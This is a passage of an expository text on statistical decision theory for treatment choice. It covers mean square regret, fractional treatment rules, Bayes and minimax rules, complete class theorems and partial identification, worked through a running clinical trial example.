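Within a state, regret is a constant minus welfare, so the two have the same variance. A planner who uses mean squared regret therefore dislikes rules whose results depend heavily on which patients entered the trial. This holds only if regret is squared before it is averaged. Squaring mean regret instead would rank rules exactly as mean regret does, because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers.

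In the running example, "treat after a success" gives regret of 0.4 when the trial result is misleading, which happens with probability 0.1 in either state, and regret of 0 otherwise. Mean square regret is therefore 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016. The squared mean accounts for 0.0016 of this, and the variance for the other 0.0144.

Kitagawa and colleagues motivate the measure with a trial of 199 patients in which a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and the status quo as 0. A planner who follows the empirical success rule treats everyone after 100 successes and 99 failures, but would treat no one if one of those successes had been a failure.

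### Moving a small share to the other treatment

Take any singleton rule and change it slightly. Whenever the planner would have treated everyone, a small share λ now goes untreated, and whenever the planner would have treated no one, a share λ now gets the treatment. Let c be the gap between the two treatments in a given state and e the probability that the original rule picks the worse one there. With probability 1 − e the original choice was right, and a share λ of the population now gets the wrong treatment. With probability e it was wrong, and the share wrongly treated falls from 1 to 1 − λ. Mean square regret is then

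c² × [(1 − e)λ² + e(1 − λ)²] = c² × [e − λ(2e − λ)].

The original rule has λ = 0 and a score of c²e. The change lowers the score whenever 0 < λ < 2e. If the error probabilities in the two states are e₁ and e₂, the fractional rule is better in both states exactly when λ is below twice the smaller of them. The sizes of the gaps don't matter because c² multiplies the whole expression.

In the running example both error probabilities are 0.1, so any positive λ below 0.2 lowers mean square regret, and λ = 0.1 lowers it most. The planner then treats 10% of the population after a failure and 90% after a success. Regret is 0.04 instead of 0 when the trial points to the better treatment, and 0.36 instead of 0.4 when it points to the worse one. Mean square regret is therefore 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.1296 = 0.0144 in each state, down from 0.016, while mean regret rises from 0.04 to 0.072.

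This is the square case of Lemma 3.1 in Kitagawa and colleagues, which covers any smooth, strictly increasing g whose slope is zero at zero regret. The result depends on that zero slope. When the original choice was right, moving a few people to the worse treatment raises regret from zero, where g is flat, so g barely increases. When it was wrong, moving the same people lowers regret from c, where g is steep, so g falls by more. A small enough shift therefore always lowers the expected value of g, even if errors are rare.

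If g is not flat at zero, the conclusion can fail. Suppose g(r) = r + r², so that the planner cares about both the mean and the mean square of regret. In the running example, the trial is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so a shift helps only if g is more than nine times as steep at a regret of 0.4 as at zero. Here g is only 1.8 times as steep, so "treat after a success" is undominated again.

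Curved welfare behaves much like this mixed case. If welfare is 2s − s², where s is the success rate, regret is 2(1 − s*)r + r², where s* is the best rate achievable in that state and r is the shortfall from it. The weight on the linear term is five times as large in the bad state, where s* is 0.5, as in the good state, where it is 0.9. Kitagawa and colleagues make the general point that a curved welfare function mixes the mean, the mean square and higher powers of regret in proportions that change with the state.

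### Why the data matter

The formula for the shift gives no improvement when the original rule never errs in one of the states. "Always treat" has zero regret in the good state, where any split has positive regret, so no fixed split can dominate it. For the same reason, no fixed split can dominate "never treat", which has zero regret in the bad state. Both rules ignore the trial, so their welfare has no sampling variance to remove.

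By contrast, a rule that picks one treatment for everyone by flipping a fair coin has an error probability of one half in each state. The formula then allows any λ between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.5 is best. At λ = 0.5 the planner gives half the population the new treatment whichever way the coin lands, and mean square regret falls from 0.08 to 0.04 in each state. A fixed split also has lower mean square regret than an unfair coin. If the coin picks the new treatment with probability q, its mean square regret is c²q in the bad state and c²(1 − q) in the good one, against c²q² and c²(1 − q)² for a fixed split that treats a share q. The two rules have the same mean regret in each state.

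| Rule | Mean regret (bad state, good state) | Mean square regret (bad state, good state) |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.16 |
| One fair coin toss for everyone | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Always treat half | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Treat after a success | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.016, 0.016 |
| Treat 10% after a failure, 90% after a success | 0.072, 0.072 | 0.0144, 0.0144 |

A singleton rule that responds to trial data resembles the coin toss, because chance in the sample decides the treatment of the whole population at once, although the trial leads to the right treatment more often than a coin would. Setting λ = 0.5 in the formula turns any singleton rule into "always treat half", which does better than the singleton rule in any state where e is above 0.25.

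Mean square regret bears on Manski's puzzle, in which a nearly worthless trial was enough to end the even split under mean regret. When the new treatment works for 49% of patients in the bad state and 51% in the good one, a one-patient trial misleads 49% of the time. "Always treat half" then dominates "treat after a success", with about half the mean square regret. The planner can do very slightly better by treating 49% after a failure and 51% after a success. The share treated therefore changes gradually as the evidence improves, as one would expect if the earlier jump came from a measure that ignores the spread of regret.

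In the running example, where a and b are again the shares treated after a failure and after a success, the undominated rules are "never treat", "always treat", and the rules for which the odds b/(1 − b) are exactly 81 times the odds a/(1 − a). Examples are treating 10% after a failure and 90% after a success, or 50% and 98.8%. The factor is 81 because a success multiplies the odds of the good state by 81 relative to a failure. If the ratio of b's odds to a's odds is below 81, the planner can gain in both states by slightly lowering a and raising b. If it is above 81, the planner can gain by slightly raising a and lowering b. Under mean regret the undominated rules were those with a = 0 or b = 1, so only "never treat" and "always treat" are undominated under both criteria.

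### From two states to many

A planner usually thinks that more than two states are possible, and a rule that dominates across two of them may do worse in a third. In the running example, the third state could be one in which the new treatment works for 99% of patients. The trial then misleads the planner only 1% of the time, so a shift lowers mean square regret in that state only if it moves less than 2% of the population. Moving 10% raises it there from 0.0024 to 0.0043. Moving 1% lowers it in all three states, though in the original two it falls only from 0.016 to 0.0157.

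Kitagawa and colleagues prove two theorems about larger sets of states. Theorem 3.1 needs few assumptions and has a correspondingly modest conclusion. A class of rules is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every state. Under mean regret, the threshold rules are essentially complete by the Karlin–Rubin theorem. By Theorem 3.1, singleton rules are not essentially complete when g is smooth, strictly increasing and flat at zero, and the possible states include one where the treatment helps and one where it harms. This holds for any distribution of the data. The theorem covers singleton rules that err with positive probability in both of these states, and those that are certain to treat everyone in both or no one in both.

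The proof uses only those two states. A Bayes rule for a prior that puts equal weight on them is undominated across the pair, because the prior gives both positive weight. It also cannot tie with "always treat" or "never treat", since moving slightly away from either lowers the average of g. Now suppose that singleton rules were essentially complete. Some singleton rule would then do at least as well as this Bayes rule in every state, including these two. It could not be a fixed choice, because neither fixed choice ties with the Bayes rule. Nor could it be a rule that sometimes errs in both states, because Lemma 3.1 supplies a fractional rule that beats it in both, and that fractional rule would dominate the Bayes rule. Singleton rules are therefore not essentially complete, and adding more states does not change this, because a singleton rule would still have to do at least as well as the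 Bayes rule in these two.

So a planner cannot discard fractional rules in advance. It doesn't follow that every singleton rule is dominated, which would require a single rival that does at least as well in all the states together. Theorem 3.2 establishes this for threshold rules under stronger assumptions:

- g is a power of regret with an exponent above 1, such as the square (up to a constant factor).
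- The planner has an estimate x of the treatment effect τ whose density has the form A(τ)e^(xτ)h(x). A normally distributed estimate with variance 1 qualifies.
- The effect lies between −τ̄ and τ̄ for some finite limit τ̄.
- The cut-off lies inside the range of possible estimates.

The rule that treats everyone when the estimate reaches the cut-off, and no one otherwise, is dominated under the nonlinear regret criterion but not under mean regret.

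The proof uses the same shift λ in every state. A threshold rule is least likely to err when the effect is at its largest in either direction. Because the effect is bounded, the error probability has a positive lower bound across all states with a nonzero effect, and a λ below that bound lowers the score in each of them. When the effect is zero, all rules have the same score.

Without the limit on the effect, singleton rules can be undominated, even under mean square regret. In the one-patient trial, suppose that the new treatment's success rate could be anything between 0 and 1. As the true rate approaches 1, the trial almost always succeeds, and the mean square regret of "treat after a success" falls to zero. The mean square regret of a rule that held anyone back after a success would stay positive, so a rule that dominates "treat after a success" must also treat everyone after a success.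 The same reasoning near a rate of 0 shows that it must treat no one after a failure, which makes it the same rule, so "treat after a success" is undominated. The empirical success rule is likewise undominated for normal data if the effect can be arbitrarily large. A very large effect makes small positive estimates far more common than negative ones, so any rule that holds people back after positive estimates has higher mean square regret when the effect is that large.

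Even with a limit on the size of the effect, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the estimate has a standard error of 1 and the effect lies between −3 and 3, the empirical success rule errs with probability 0.00135 at the extremes, so λ must be below 0.0027 for the fractional rule to dominate. Taking λ = 0.00135 lowers mean square regret at an effect of 1 from 0.1587 to 0.1582. The practical case for fractional rules therefore rests less on dominance than on the rules that a Bayesian or minimax planner would choose under mean square regret.

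### The Bayes rule matches the posterior probability

A Bayesian planner can again wait for the data and minimize the expected loss given what they show. Suppose that there are two states, in which the new treatment is better or worse by the same amount c, and that after the trial the planner gives the good state probability q. Treating a share z gives expected squared regret of

c² × [q(1 − z)² + (1 − q)z²].

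Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = q, so the planner treats a share of the population equal to the probability that the treatment helps. In the running example with even prior odds, that probability is 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, so the Bayes rule is the same 90% and 10% split that the shift λ = 0.1 produced. The prior gives both states positive probability, so no rule dominates this one across the two states. Its mean square regret is the same in both states, so it is also the minimax rule, because any rule with a lower maximum would have a lower average.

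Statisticians call this posterior-probability matching. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, and it is now a common method for bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options and learns from each result. Giving some people the option that currently looks worse produces information for later choices. Kitagawa and colleagues derive the same rule for a planner who chooses only once and so has no later use for the information.

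If the possible gain and loss differ in size, the planner weights each probability by the square of the corresponding effect. In general, the share treated is the expected value of τ² counted only where τ is positive, divided by the expected value of τ². In the variation where the standard treatment works for 70% of patients, the new one gains 0.2 in the good state and loses 0.6 in the bad state. After a success, the good state has probability 0.9 and the new treatment is better on average, so a planner who averages regret itself would treat everyone. A planner who squares regret would treat half the population, since 0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.36) = 0.5.

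The exponent k on regret controls how far the planner hedges. If the treatment effect is the same size whether it is positive or negative, the ratio of treated to untreated people equals the posterior odds that treatment is better, raised to the power 1/(k − 1). With posterior odds of 9 to 1, the planner treats 75% of people if k = 3, 90% if k = 2 and 98.8% if k = 1.5, and this share approaches 100% as k approaches 1.

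Theorem 4.1 of Kitagawa and colleagues gives the general result. Suppose g is flat at zero, some rule has finite risk, and the planner always believes, after seeing the data, that the treatment might help and might harm. Then the Bayes rule treats only part of the population after almost every possible result.

Squaring regret reduces the effect of small differences between priors on treatment and increases the effect of moderate ones. Before any trial, the official who puts the chance of the good state at 49% treats 49% of the population, and the one who puts it at 51% treats 51%. Under mean regret, the first treats no one and the second treats everyone. After a success in the one-patient trial, officials with prior probabilities of 20% and 80% treat 69% and 97% of the population under squared regret. After a failure, they treat 3% and 31%. Under mean regret, these two officials adopt the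 same rule.

### The minimax rule

Without data, squaring regret does not change a minimax planner's choice, because there is no sampling variance and the share that minimizes the larger of two regrets also minimizes the larger of their squares. With data, Kitagawa and colleagues solve the problem for an estimate x that is normally distributed around the true effect τ with a standard error of 1, where τ can be any real number. They guess the least favourable prior and then check the guess.

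A symmetry argument suggests a prior with probability one half on each of two effects, τ and −τ. The likelihood of x under τ is e^(2τx) times its likelihood under −τ. The Bayes rule matches the posterior probability, so it treats a share

e^(2τx) / (e^(2τx) + 1),

which is a logistic function of the estimate. It remains to choose τ. If τ is close to zero, mistakes cost little, and if it is large, the data reveal the right treatment. The average mean square regret of the Bayes rule is highest in between, at τ ≈ 1.23. Kitagawa and colleagues then prove that the logistic rule with this constant has its largest mean square regret at exactly 1.23 and −1.23. Its worst case therefore equals its average under the prior. No other rule can have a lower average under that prior, so none can have a lower maximum, and the logistic rule is minimax (Theorem 4.2).

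Under mean regret, the planner does not need to find the constant, because the empirical success rule is the Bayes rule for every symmetric two-point prior. Under nonlinear regret, the constant determines how steeply the share treated rises with the estimated treatment effect.

For other kinds of data, the planner can replace x with the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Kitagawa and colleagues use the approach of Hirano and Porter to show that the resulting rule is minimax optimal for mean square regret in large samples. In the trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, the planner treats 54% of the population, and 46% if one success becomes a failure. The table gives the share treated for four larger estimates, next to the Bayes rule for a flat prior and the plain posterior probability under that prior.

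| Estimate, in standard errors | Minimax rule | Bayes rule, flat prior | Posterior probability, flat prior | Empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 69% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.84 | 89% | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| 1.64 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 95% | 100% |
| 2.33 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 99% | 100% |

When the estimate is positive, the Bayes rule treats a larger fraction of people than the posterior probability that the effect is positive, because large positive effects are more likely than large negative ones and squaring gives large effects more weight. The Bayes and minimax rules coincide in large samples under mean regret but differ under mean square regret, though their scores are similar.

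Kitagawa and colleagues also simulated 10,000 trials with a true effect of 1 and a standard error of 1. The best choice is to treat everyone, so regret equals the share left untreated.

| | Empirical success rule | Minimax rule for mean square regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Mean square regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |

The empirical success rule's regret is always 0 or 1, so its mean regret equals its mean squared regret. It has a 16% chance of the largest possible regret, while the minimax rule has a 1.4% chance of a regret above 0.95. The minimax rule's mean regret is about 30% higher, so whether a planner should prefer it depends on whether squared regret is the right criterion.

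The minimax rule does not dominate the empirical success rule. At a true effect of 3, its mean square regret is about 0.0139, compared with 0.0121 for the empirical success rule, because it still leaves some people untreated after almost conclusive results.

Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that researchers could report the minimax share as a measure of how strongly the data favour a treatment, even when no one has to choose one. A result that barely passes a one-sided 5% test corresponds to a share of about 98%. However, the share is the posterior probability of a positive effect only under a prior that puts the effect exactly 1.23 standard errors above or below zero. Because the standard error shrinks as the trial grows, this prior depends on the size of the trial, and it is hard to imagine anyone believing it. The share makes better sense as a recommendation for a planner who dislikes large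 regret.

The rule also stays fractional when even unlimited data could not settle which treatment is better. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), it does so no matter how severe this identification problem is, whereas the minimax rule for mean regret splits the population only when the data are uninformative enough.

### How many patients a trial needs

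The choice of measure also affects how many patients a planner must enrol to keep regret below a chosen level in every state. For normal data with standard deviation σ and a status quo with a known average outcome, the empirical success rule's largest mean regret with n patients is 0.17σ/√n, so keeping it below 1% of σ takes 289 patients.

The largest mean square regret is 0.1657σ²/n for the empirical success rule and 0.1199σ²/n for the minimax rule. To match the minimax rule's guarantee on mean square regret with 209 patients, the empirical success rule therefore needs 289, nearly 40% more.

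The gap is much wider for significance tests. A planner who uses a one-sided 5% test usually picks a sample large enough to detect some effect with a given probability. Detecting an effect of 0.2σ with probability 80% takes 155 patients. The test's largest mean square regret is about 1.446σ²/n, roughly twelve times that of the minimax rule. With the minimax rule, 13 patients would be enough to keep the largest mean square regret as low as the test does with 155.

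These comparisons favor the logistic rule because they use the measure on which it is minimax. The empirical success rule does better on mean regret. Its largest mean regret is about 0.17σ/√n, against about 0.21σ/√n for the logistic rule, which would need about 50% more patients to match it. The case against the test is stronger, since the test also does far worse than the best rule on mean regret.

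### Unequal regret between groups

A planner can also have a reason to square regret when there is no sampling error. *Leave No One Undermined* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2025) considers a planner who knows how a treatment affects each group but cannot treat the groups differently, because the law forbids it or group membership is costly to observe. Squaring each group's regret before averaging across groups penalizes rules that leave some groups much further than others from their best possible outcome.

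Their example is a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. It improved the job prospects of those from the poorest backgrounds and harmed those of adolescents from somewhat better-off families. The average effect was positive, so a planner who averages regret enrols everyone. On the study's index of job prospects, regret is then 0 for the poorest group and 0.22 for the other. A planner who squares regret enrols 88% of the adolescents, which changes the two regrets to 0.08 and 0.19 and raises the average from 0.12 to 0.14. A planner who cubes regret enrols 82%. The formula for the fraction enrolled is the same as the Bayesian planner's, with each group's share of the population in place of the probability of each state.

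Squaring regret still matters if the planner has to treat everyone alike, because the planner then compares the average squared gain with the average squared loss instead of the average gain with the average loss. In the variation where the standard treatment works for 70% of patients, the average squared gain and loss are equal after a successful one-patient trial. The planner is then indifferent between the two treatments, while a planner who minimizes mean regret would give everyone the new one.

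Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that someone who cannot split the population could read the fractional share as a probabilistic recommendation. But a planner should not follow it by drawing lots once for the whole population. In the running example, drawing lots with the 90% and 10% shares would give everyone the wrong treatment 18% of the time, and mean square regret would be 0.0288 in each state, compared with 0.016 for "treat after a success".

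## Does avoiding dominance make a planner a Bayesian?

Kitagawa and colleagues looked for a minimax rule and found one that is also the Bayes rule for a prior on two treatment effects. Bayesians cite complete class theorems to argue that something like this had to happen. A class of rules is complete if, for each rule outside it, some rule inside dominates it. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a slightly weaker result for the class of Bayes rules for all possible priors. Under some conditions, for any rule outside this class, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. A planner who refuses to state a prior but avoids dominated rules would then do what some Bayesian would have done.

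*On Experiments* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a rule is undominated if and only if it is Bayes for some prior, and that choosing an undominated rule is "equivalent" to choosing a prior. This combines claims that hold under different conditions. The table assumes finitely many states and a planner who can randomize between rules.

| Claim | Risk set with flat sides | Risk set with a curved edge |
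|---|---|---|
| A rule that is Bayes for a full-support prior is undominated | True | True |
| An undominated rule is Bayes for some prior | True | True |
| An undominated rule is Bayes for a full-support prior | True | Can be false |
| A rule that is Bayes for some prior is undominated | Can be false | Can be false |

The claim in the top row is the full-support theorem. The claim in the bottom row failed in the earlier example where the new treatment never worked in the bad state. There, "never treat" was a Bayes rule for a planner certain of that state, but "treat after a success" dominated it.

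### From an undominated rule to a prior

Polson and Zantedeschi prove geometrically that every undominated rule is Bayes for some prior. Each rule is a point on a graph of mean regret in the two states. A rule with lower regret than an undominated rule in one state and no higher regret in the other would dominate it, so the region below and to the left of the undominated rule's point is empty. The risk set, which contains the points for all the rules, is convex because a planner who tosses a coin between two rules can reach any point on the line between them. By a standard theorem of geometry, a straight line therefore passes through the undominated rule's point with the whole risk set on one side and the empty region on the other.

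This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the empty region, so its equation can be written as w₁x + w₂y = r, where neither weight is negative. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and under that prior no rule has a lower average than the marked one. With more states, a flat surface replaces the line. But the line may be vertical or horizontal, in which case one state has zero weight and the prior gives that state zero probability.

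A coin toss between two treatments can dominate a third treatment that neither dominates alone. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) gives a game with the same structure as x-pox, where treatment a works only under hypothesis A and b only under B. In x-pox terms, the example adds a treatment c that saves 40% of patients under either hypothesis. Neither a nor b dominates c, yet no prior makes c the best choice, since whichever of a and b is more likely to work has an expected survival rate of at least 50%. A fair coin toss between a and b has an expected survival rate of 50% under both hypotheses, so it dominates c. If c saved 70% instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a planner who considers the hypotheses equally likely.

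### When the prior can cover every state

In the running example, every rule that is undominated under mean regret is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives both states positive probability. The earlier calculation with p, the chance of the good state, showed this.

The same is true after the change that gave the new treatment a success rate of 0 in the bad state. The left side of the risk set is then vertical, with "treat after a success" at its lower end, and the next side runs from there to "always treat" with a slope of −0.08. A line through "treat after a success" can therefore tilt from vertical to that slope without cutting into the risk set, so the rule is Bayes for every p from 0 to about 0.93. Almost all of those priors give both states positive probability.

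Such tilting works whenever the risk set has finitely many corners. Under mean regret, this holds if there are finitely many states, because a trial with N patients allows only 2^(N+1) singleton rules and every fractional rule has the same mean regret as some random choice among them.

Game theorists know the result from David Pearce's work in 1984. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, presents it in two parts, for two players with finitely many strategies each:

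- A strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent if and only if no mix of strategies does better against everything the opponent might play.
- A strategy is a best reply to a belief that gives every opposing strategy positive probability if and only if no mix weakly dominates it, meaning that it does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against at least one.

If the opponent's strategies are the states and the belief is the prior, the planner's notion of dominance is weak dominance. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) calls the part about strict dominance the "Wald-Pearce Lemma". It shows that the loose version of the complete class theorem guarantees only that, if a rule is Bayes for some prior, no rival is better in every state at once. The rule "never treat" met this condition even though it was dominated.

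Cheng and Börgers prove a general version that also covers choices between experiments and between lotteries. They start with a rule that is best under no full-support prior and construct a mix of other rules that dominates it, rather than looking for a prior that supports an undominated rule.

If a rule is undominated and no mix of other rules matches it in every state, some prior makes it the only best choice. In the running example, "never treat", "treat after a success" and "always treat" meet both conditions. The rules on the edges between them are also undominated, but a Bayesian could do without them because each performs the same in every state as a random choice between two of these three rules.

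Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, state that the prior can give every state positive probability when there are finitely many states and the rules are built from a finite list. They take this result from an earlier source, although Cheng and Börgers thought that statisticians had not noticed it.

### A curved edge

If the planner has no trial data and scores rules by mean square regret, treating a share z of people scores 0.16z² in the bad state and 0.16(1 − z)² in the good one. As z rises from 0 to 1, the pair (bad-state score, good-state score) moves from (0, 0.16) to (0.16, 0) along a curve that bends towards the origin.

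"Always treat" is at the right-hand end of the curve and, as before, undominated. But a Bayesian with squared regret treats a share equal to p, so only a planner who is certain that the new treatment works (p = 1) would treat everyone. On the graph, the curve becomes horizontal at this end, and a line tilted even slightly cuts through it.

Treating 99% of the population instead of everyone lowers mean square regret by about 0.0032 in the bad state and raises it by 0.000016 in the good one, so the gain is 199 times the loss. At 99.9%, the gain is 1,999 times the loss, and the ratio grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. Treating everyone is therefore optimal only if the bad state gets zero weight. In the terms of *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), "always treat" is efficient but not "proper", so no strictly positive weights make it the best choice.

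This is consistent with Cheng and Börgers, whose theorem requires a finite list of options. If a ministry could choose only whole percentages, the curve would become a series of short straight segments, and "always treat" would be Bayes for any p of at least 0.995. With steps of a tenth of a percentage point, p would have to be at least 0.9995. In practice, then, an undominated rule is usually Bayes for some prior that gives both states positive probability, though that prior may be extreme.

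A curved edge is not always a problem. If welfare is the logarithm of the success rate and the planner averages regret without squaring it, the edge also curves, but "always treat" is Bayes for any p of at least 0.9. Under log welfare, leaving the first few people untreated causes a real loss in the good state, whereas under squared regret the loss is almost zero.

### Limits and successive priors

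"Always treat" is still the limit of Bayes rules as p approaches 1. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, study the same geometry with people in place of states and welfare weights in place of prior probabilities. They credit Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell with proving in 1953 that every undominated point is a limit of points that are best under strictly positive weights. The converse holds with two people, but Che and colleagues give an example with three people in which another point dominates the limit.

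They show that an option is undominated if and only if it survives a sequence of rounds. In each round, the planner keeps only the remaining options with the best weighted total. Some people may have zero weight in the earlier rounds, but everyone must have positive weight in the last round.

A planner can also choose among treatment rules in rounds, using a second prior only to break ties left by the first. If the new treatment never works in the bad state, a first prior with all its weight on that state leaves "never treat" tied with "treat after a success", and a second prior with some weight on the good state breaks the tie in favor of treating after a success. Under squared regret, a first prior with all its weight on the good state leaves only "always treat", so no second prior is needed. This procedure is close to ordinary Bayesian practice but not the same, because an ordinary Bayesian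 uses one prior.

### Infinitely many states

If the new treatment's success rate can be anything from 0 to 1, showing that undominated rules are Bayes takes stronger conditions. Duanmu and Roy's survey of results since Wald includes a theorem that the Bayes rules form a complete class if the sets of possible states and actions are closed and bounded, and the probabilities of the data, the loss and every rule's mean loss are continuous. A trial with yes-or-no outcomes meets these conditions, so each of the planner's undominated rules is Bayes for some prior over success rates.

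That prior can be very odd. In the one-patient trial with α = 0.5, where any rate is possible and the planner uses mean square regret, "treat after a success" is undominated. A Bayesian treats everyone after a success only if sure that the new treatment is no worse than the standard one, so the prior must rule out every rate above 0 and below 0.5. Treating no one after a failure likewise requires ruling out every rate above 0.5 and below 1. The rule is therefore Bayes only for a planner convinced that the rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, which hardly any planner who used it would believe.

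When the state can be any real number, as with an average effect on blood pressure, an undominated rule may not even be Bayes. For example, with normal data, the sample mean is an undominated estimate of a single unknown mean, but it is not Bayes for any probability distribution. According to Duanmu and Roy, Wald's strict conditions exclude this textbook problem. Later theorems show that, for certain kinds of loss and data, every undominated rule is a limit of Bayes rules. But these limits again include dominated rules, such as the sample means in Stein's problem with three or more unknown means.

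Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser remove the conditions by letting priors use hyperreal numbers, which include the ordinary numbers and also infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that a rule is undominated exactly when it is Bayes for a prior that gives every state a positive weight, possibly an infinitesimal one.

Suppose the bad state in the earlier example has an infinitesimal weight ε and the good state has weight 1 − ε. Leaving out the common factor of 0.16, "always treat" has an average squared regret of ε. A rule that treats an ordinary share z below 1 has an average of at least (1 − ε)(1 − z)², which is larger than any infinitesimal. "Always treat" therefore has lower average squared regret than every other ordinary rule, even though the prior gives both states positive weight. A rule that left an infinitesimal share ε untreated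 would score ε(1 − ε), which is slightly lower than ε, so the theorem compares "always treat" only with ordinary rules.

For any finite list of rivals, finitely many states are enough to show that no mix of the rivals dominates the rule. The theorem for finite problems then gives a positive prior on those states, and the proof uses hyperreal numbers to combine the priors for all such lists into one. *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their work on welfare weights, has a similar result with positive hyperreal weights.

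Duanmu and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as Bayesian decision-making with a looser idea of a prior, because it uses a different number system. The theorem also gives someone who doubts priors little reason to accept them. If every undominated rule has a supporting prior of this kind, then finding one for a rule already known to be undominated adds no information.

### Priors that nobody believes

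Critics of Bayesian planning can accept all these theorems and still deny that they have priors. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, says that someone who follows Wald's approach may not have the preferences of an expected-utility maximizer but will always choose like one. This is true even of a planner who uses a minimax rule.

A minimax-regret rule is usually Bayes for the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the planner's lowest achievable average regret, V, as high as possible. In well-behaved problems, V is also the lowest maximum regret the planner can achieve. A minimax-regret rule then has regret of at most V in every state, so its average regret under the least favourable prior is at most V. No rule has a lower average under that prior, so the minimax-regret rule is Bayes for it.

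Without a trial, the lowest average regret a Bayesian can achieve in the running example is the smaller of 0.4p and 0.4(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, so even odds are the least favourable prior. If the standard treatment works for 70% of patients instead of 50%, the least favourable p rises to 0.75. But the standard treatment's success rate is no evidence about whether the new one works, so the least favourable p cannot be the planner's belief about the new treatment.

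The least favourable prior also depends on the size of the trial. If any success rate is possible and α = 0.5, it puts equal weight on rates of 25% and 75% when the trial has one patient, but on about 32% and 68% when it has three. Beliefs about a drug should not depend on how many patients a trial plans to enrol. Polson and Zantedeschi make the general point that a rule can be undominated at every sample size while needing a different prior at each.

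The full-support theorem does not show that the minimax-regret rule is undominated, because the rule's prior covers only two success rates. The planner instead has to check for ties, which could allow more than one Bayes rule. With one patient, "treat after a success" is the only Bayes rule for the prior on 25% and 75%, so it is undominated. The logistic minimax rule for mean square regret is undominated for the same reason, since squaring regret leaves a single best share to treat after each estimate.

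With two patients, the same prior leaves the planner indifferent after one success. Any dominating rule would also have to be Bayes for this prior, so it could differ only in the share treated after one success. Changing that share helps in some states and hurts in others, so the minimax-regret rule is undominated here too. By contrast, in the x-pox example with a mild strain, the least favourable prior put half its weight on each of the two original hypotheses and none on the mild strain. All allocations tied under that prior, so even the dominated "everyone c" was Bayes.

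The complete class theorems support a narrower claim than Bayesians sometimes draw from them. With finitely many states, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. This does not imply that a planner must start from a prior, or believe the one that a theorem supplies afterwards.

Bayesians have a better argument when the planner makes several decisions that depend on the same unknown. Suppose that two regions of equal size are considering a new treatment without a trial. It works for the same share of patients in both, either 10% or 90%, while standard care works for 50% in the first region and 70% in the second. A planner who applies minimax regret to each region separately gives the new treatment to half of the first region and a quarter of the second. Total regret is then 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 in each state. Giving the new treatment to three quarters of the first region and nobody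 in the second lowers the total to 0.3 in each state. The planner's pair of decisions is therefore dominated, even though each decision is undominated on its own.

The planner acted as if the chance of the good state were 50% in one region and 75% in the other. A Bayesian with a single full-support prior can decide each region separately without ever choosing a dominated pair. A minimax-regret planner can reach the better pair by treating the two regions as one problem. But the share treated in one region then depends on how well standard care works in the other, and the planner must list in advance every decision that depends on the same unknown. For a ministry with hundreds of related decisions, these complications are a stronger reason to adopt one prior than any complete class theorem.

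## When data cannot show which treatment is better

In the running example, the trial patient responded to the new treatment as the planner's population would, so a large enough trial would have shown which treatment was better. With a single patient, dominance eliminated every rule except those on the two lower edges of the diamond. But planners often face partial identification, where no amount of the available kind of data would show which treatment is better. Dominance then eliminates far fewer rules, and under mean regret it often eliminates none.

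### Two states that produce the same data

Suppose the trial takes place in a foreign country, where the new treatment works for 70% of patients in both states. At home it still works for 10% of patients in the bad state and 90% in the good one, and the standard treatment works for half. The trial patient's outcome therefore cannot show which state holds.

For any rule, let m be the average share of the home population that gets the new treatment over repeated samples. The data have the same distribution in both states, so m is the same in both. Mean regret is 0.4m in the bad state and 0.4(1 − m) in the good one, which always add up to 0.4. The diamond therefore shrinks to the straight line from "never treat" to "always treat", the same risk set as with no trial, and again no rule dominates any other. This holds for a trial of any size. For example, "treat after a success" has mean regret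 of 0.28 in the bad state and 0.12 in the good one, while "treat after a failure" has 0.12 and 0.28.

### Data that narrow the range

The useless foreign trial is an extreme case. More often, the data limit the possible effects without settling whether the new treatment is better. A trial measures an effect μ (the trial effect), while the planner needs to know τ, the effect in the population to be treated. The two may differ because the trial patients were volunteers or live elsewhere, but the planner knows that they differ by at most h. Adding patients to the trial gives a more precise estimate of μ, but even if μ were known exactly, τ could lie anywhere from μ − h to μ + h.

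Missing outcomes have a similar effect. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* shows how to calculate the range of possible success rates when some patients drop out and nobody knows why. If 20% of patients drop out and 60% of the rest recover, the success rate among all patients is between 48% (if none of the missing patients recovered) and 68% (if all of them did). If the standard treatment works for half of patients, either treatment could be better, and recruiting more patients with the same dropout rate would not help.

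Further assumptions can narrow the range. In another of Manski's examples, data from three clinicians give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for patients' chance of survival. If the chance is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%, but this conclusion is only as credible as the assumption that the chances are equal.

### Every rule is undominated

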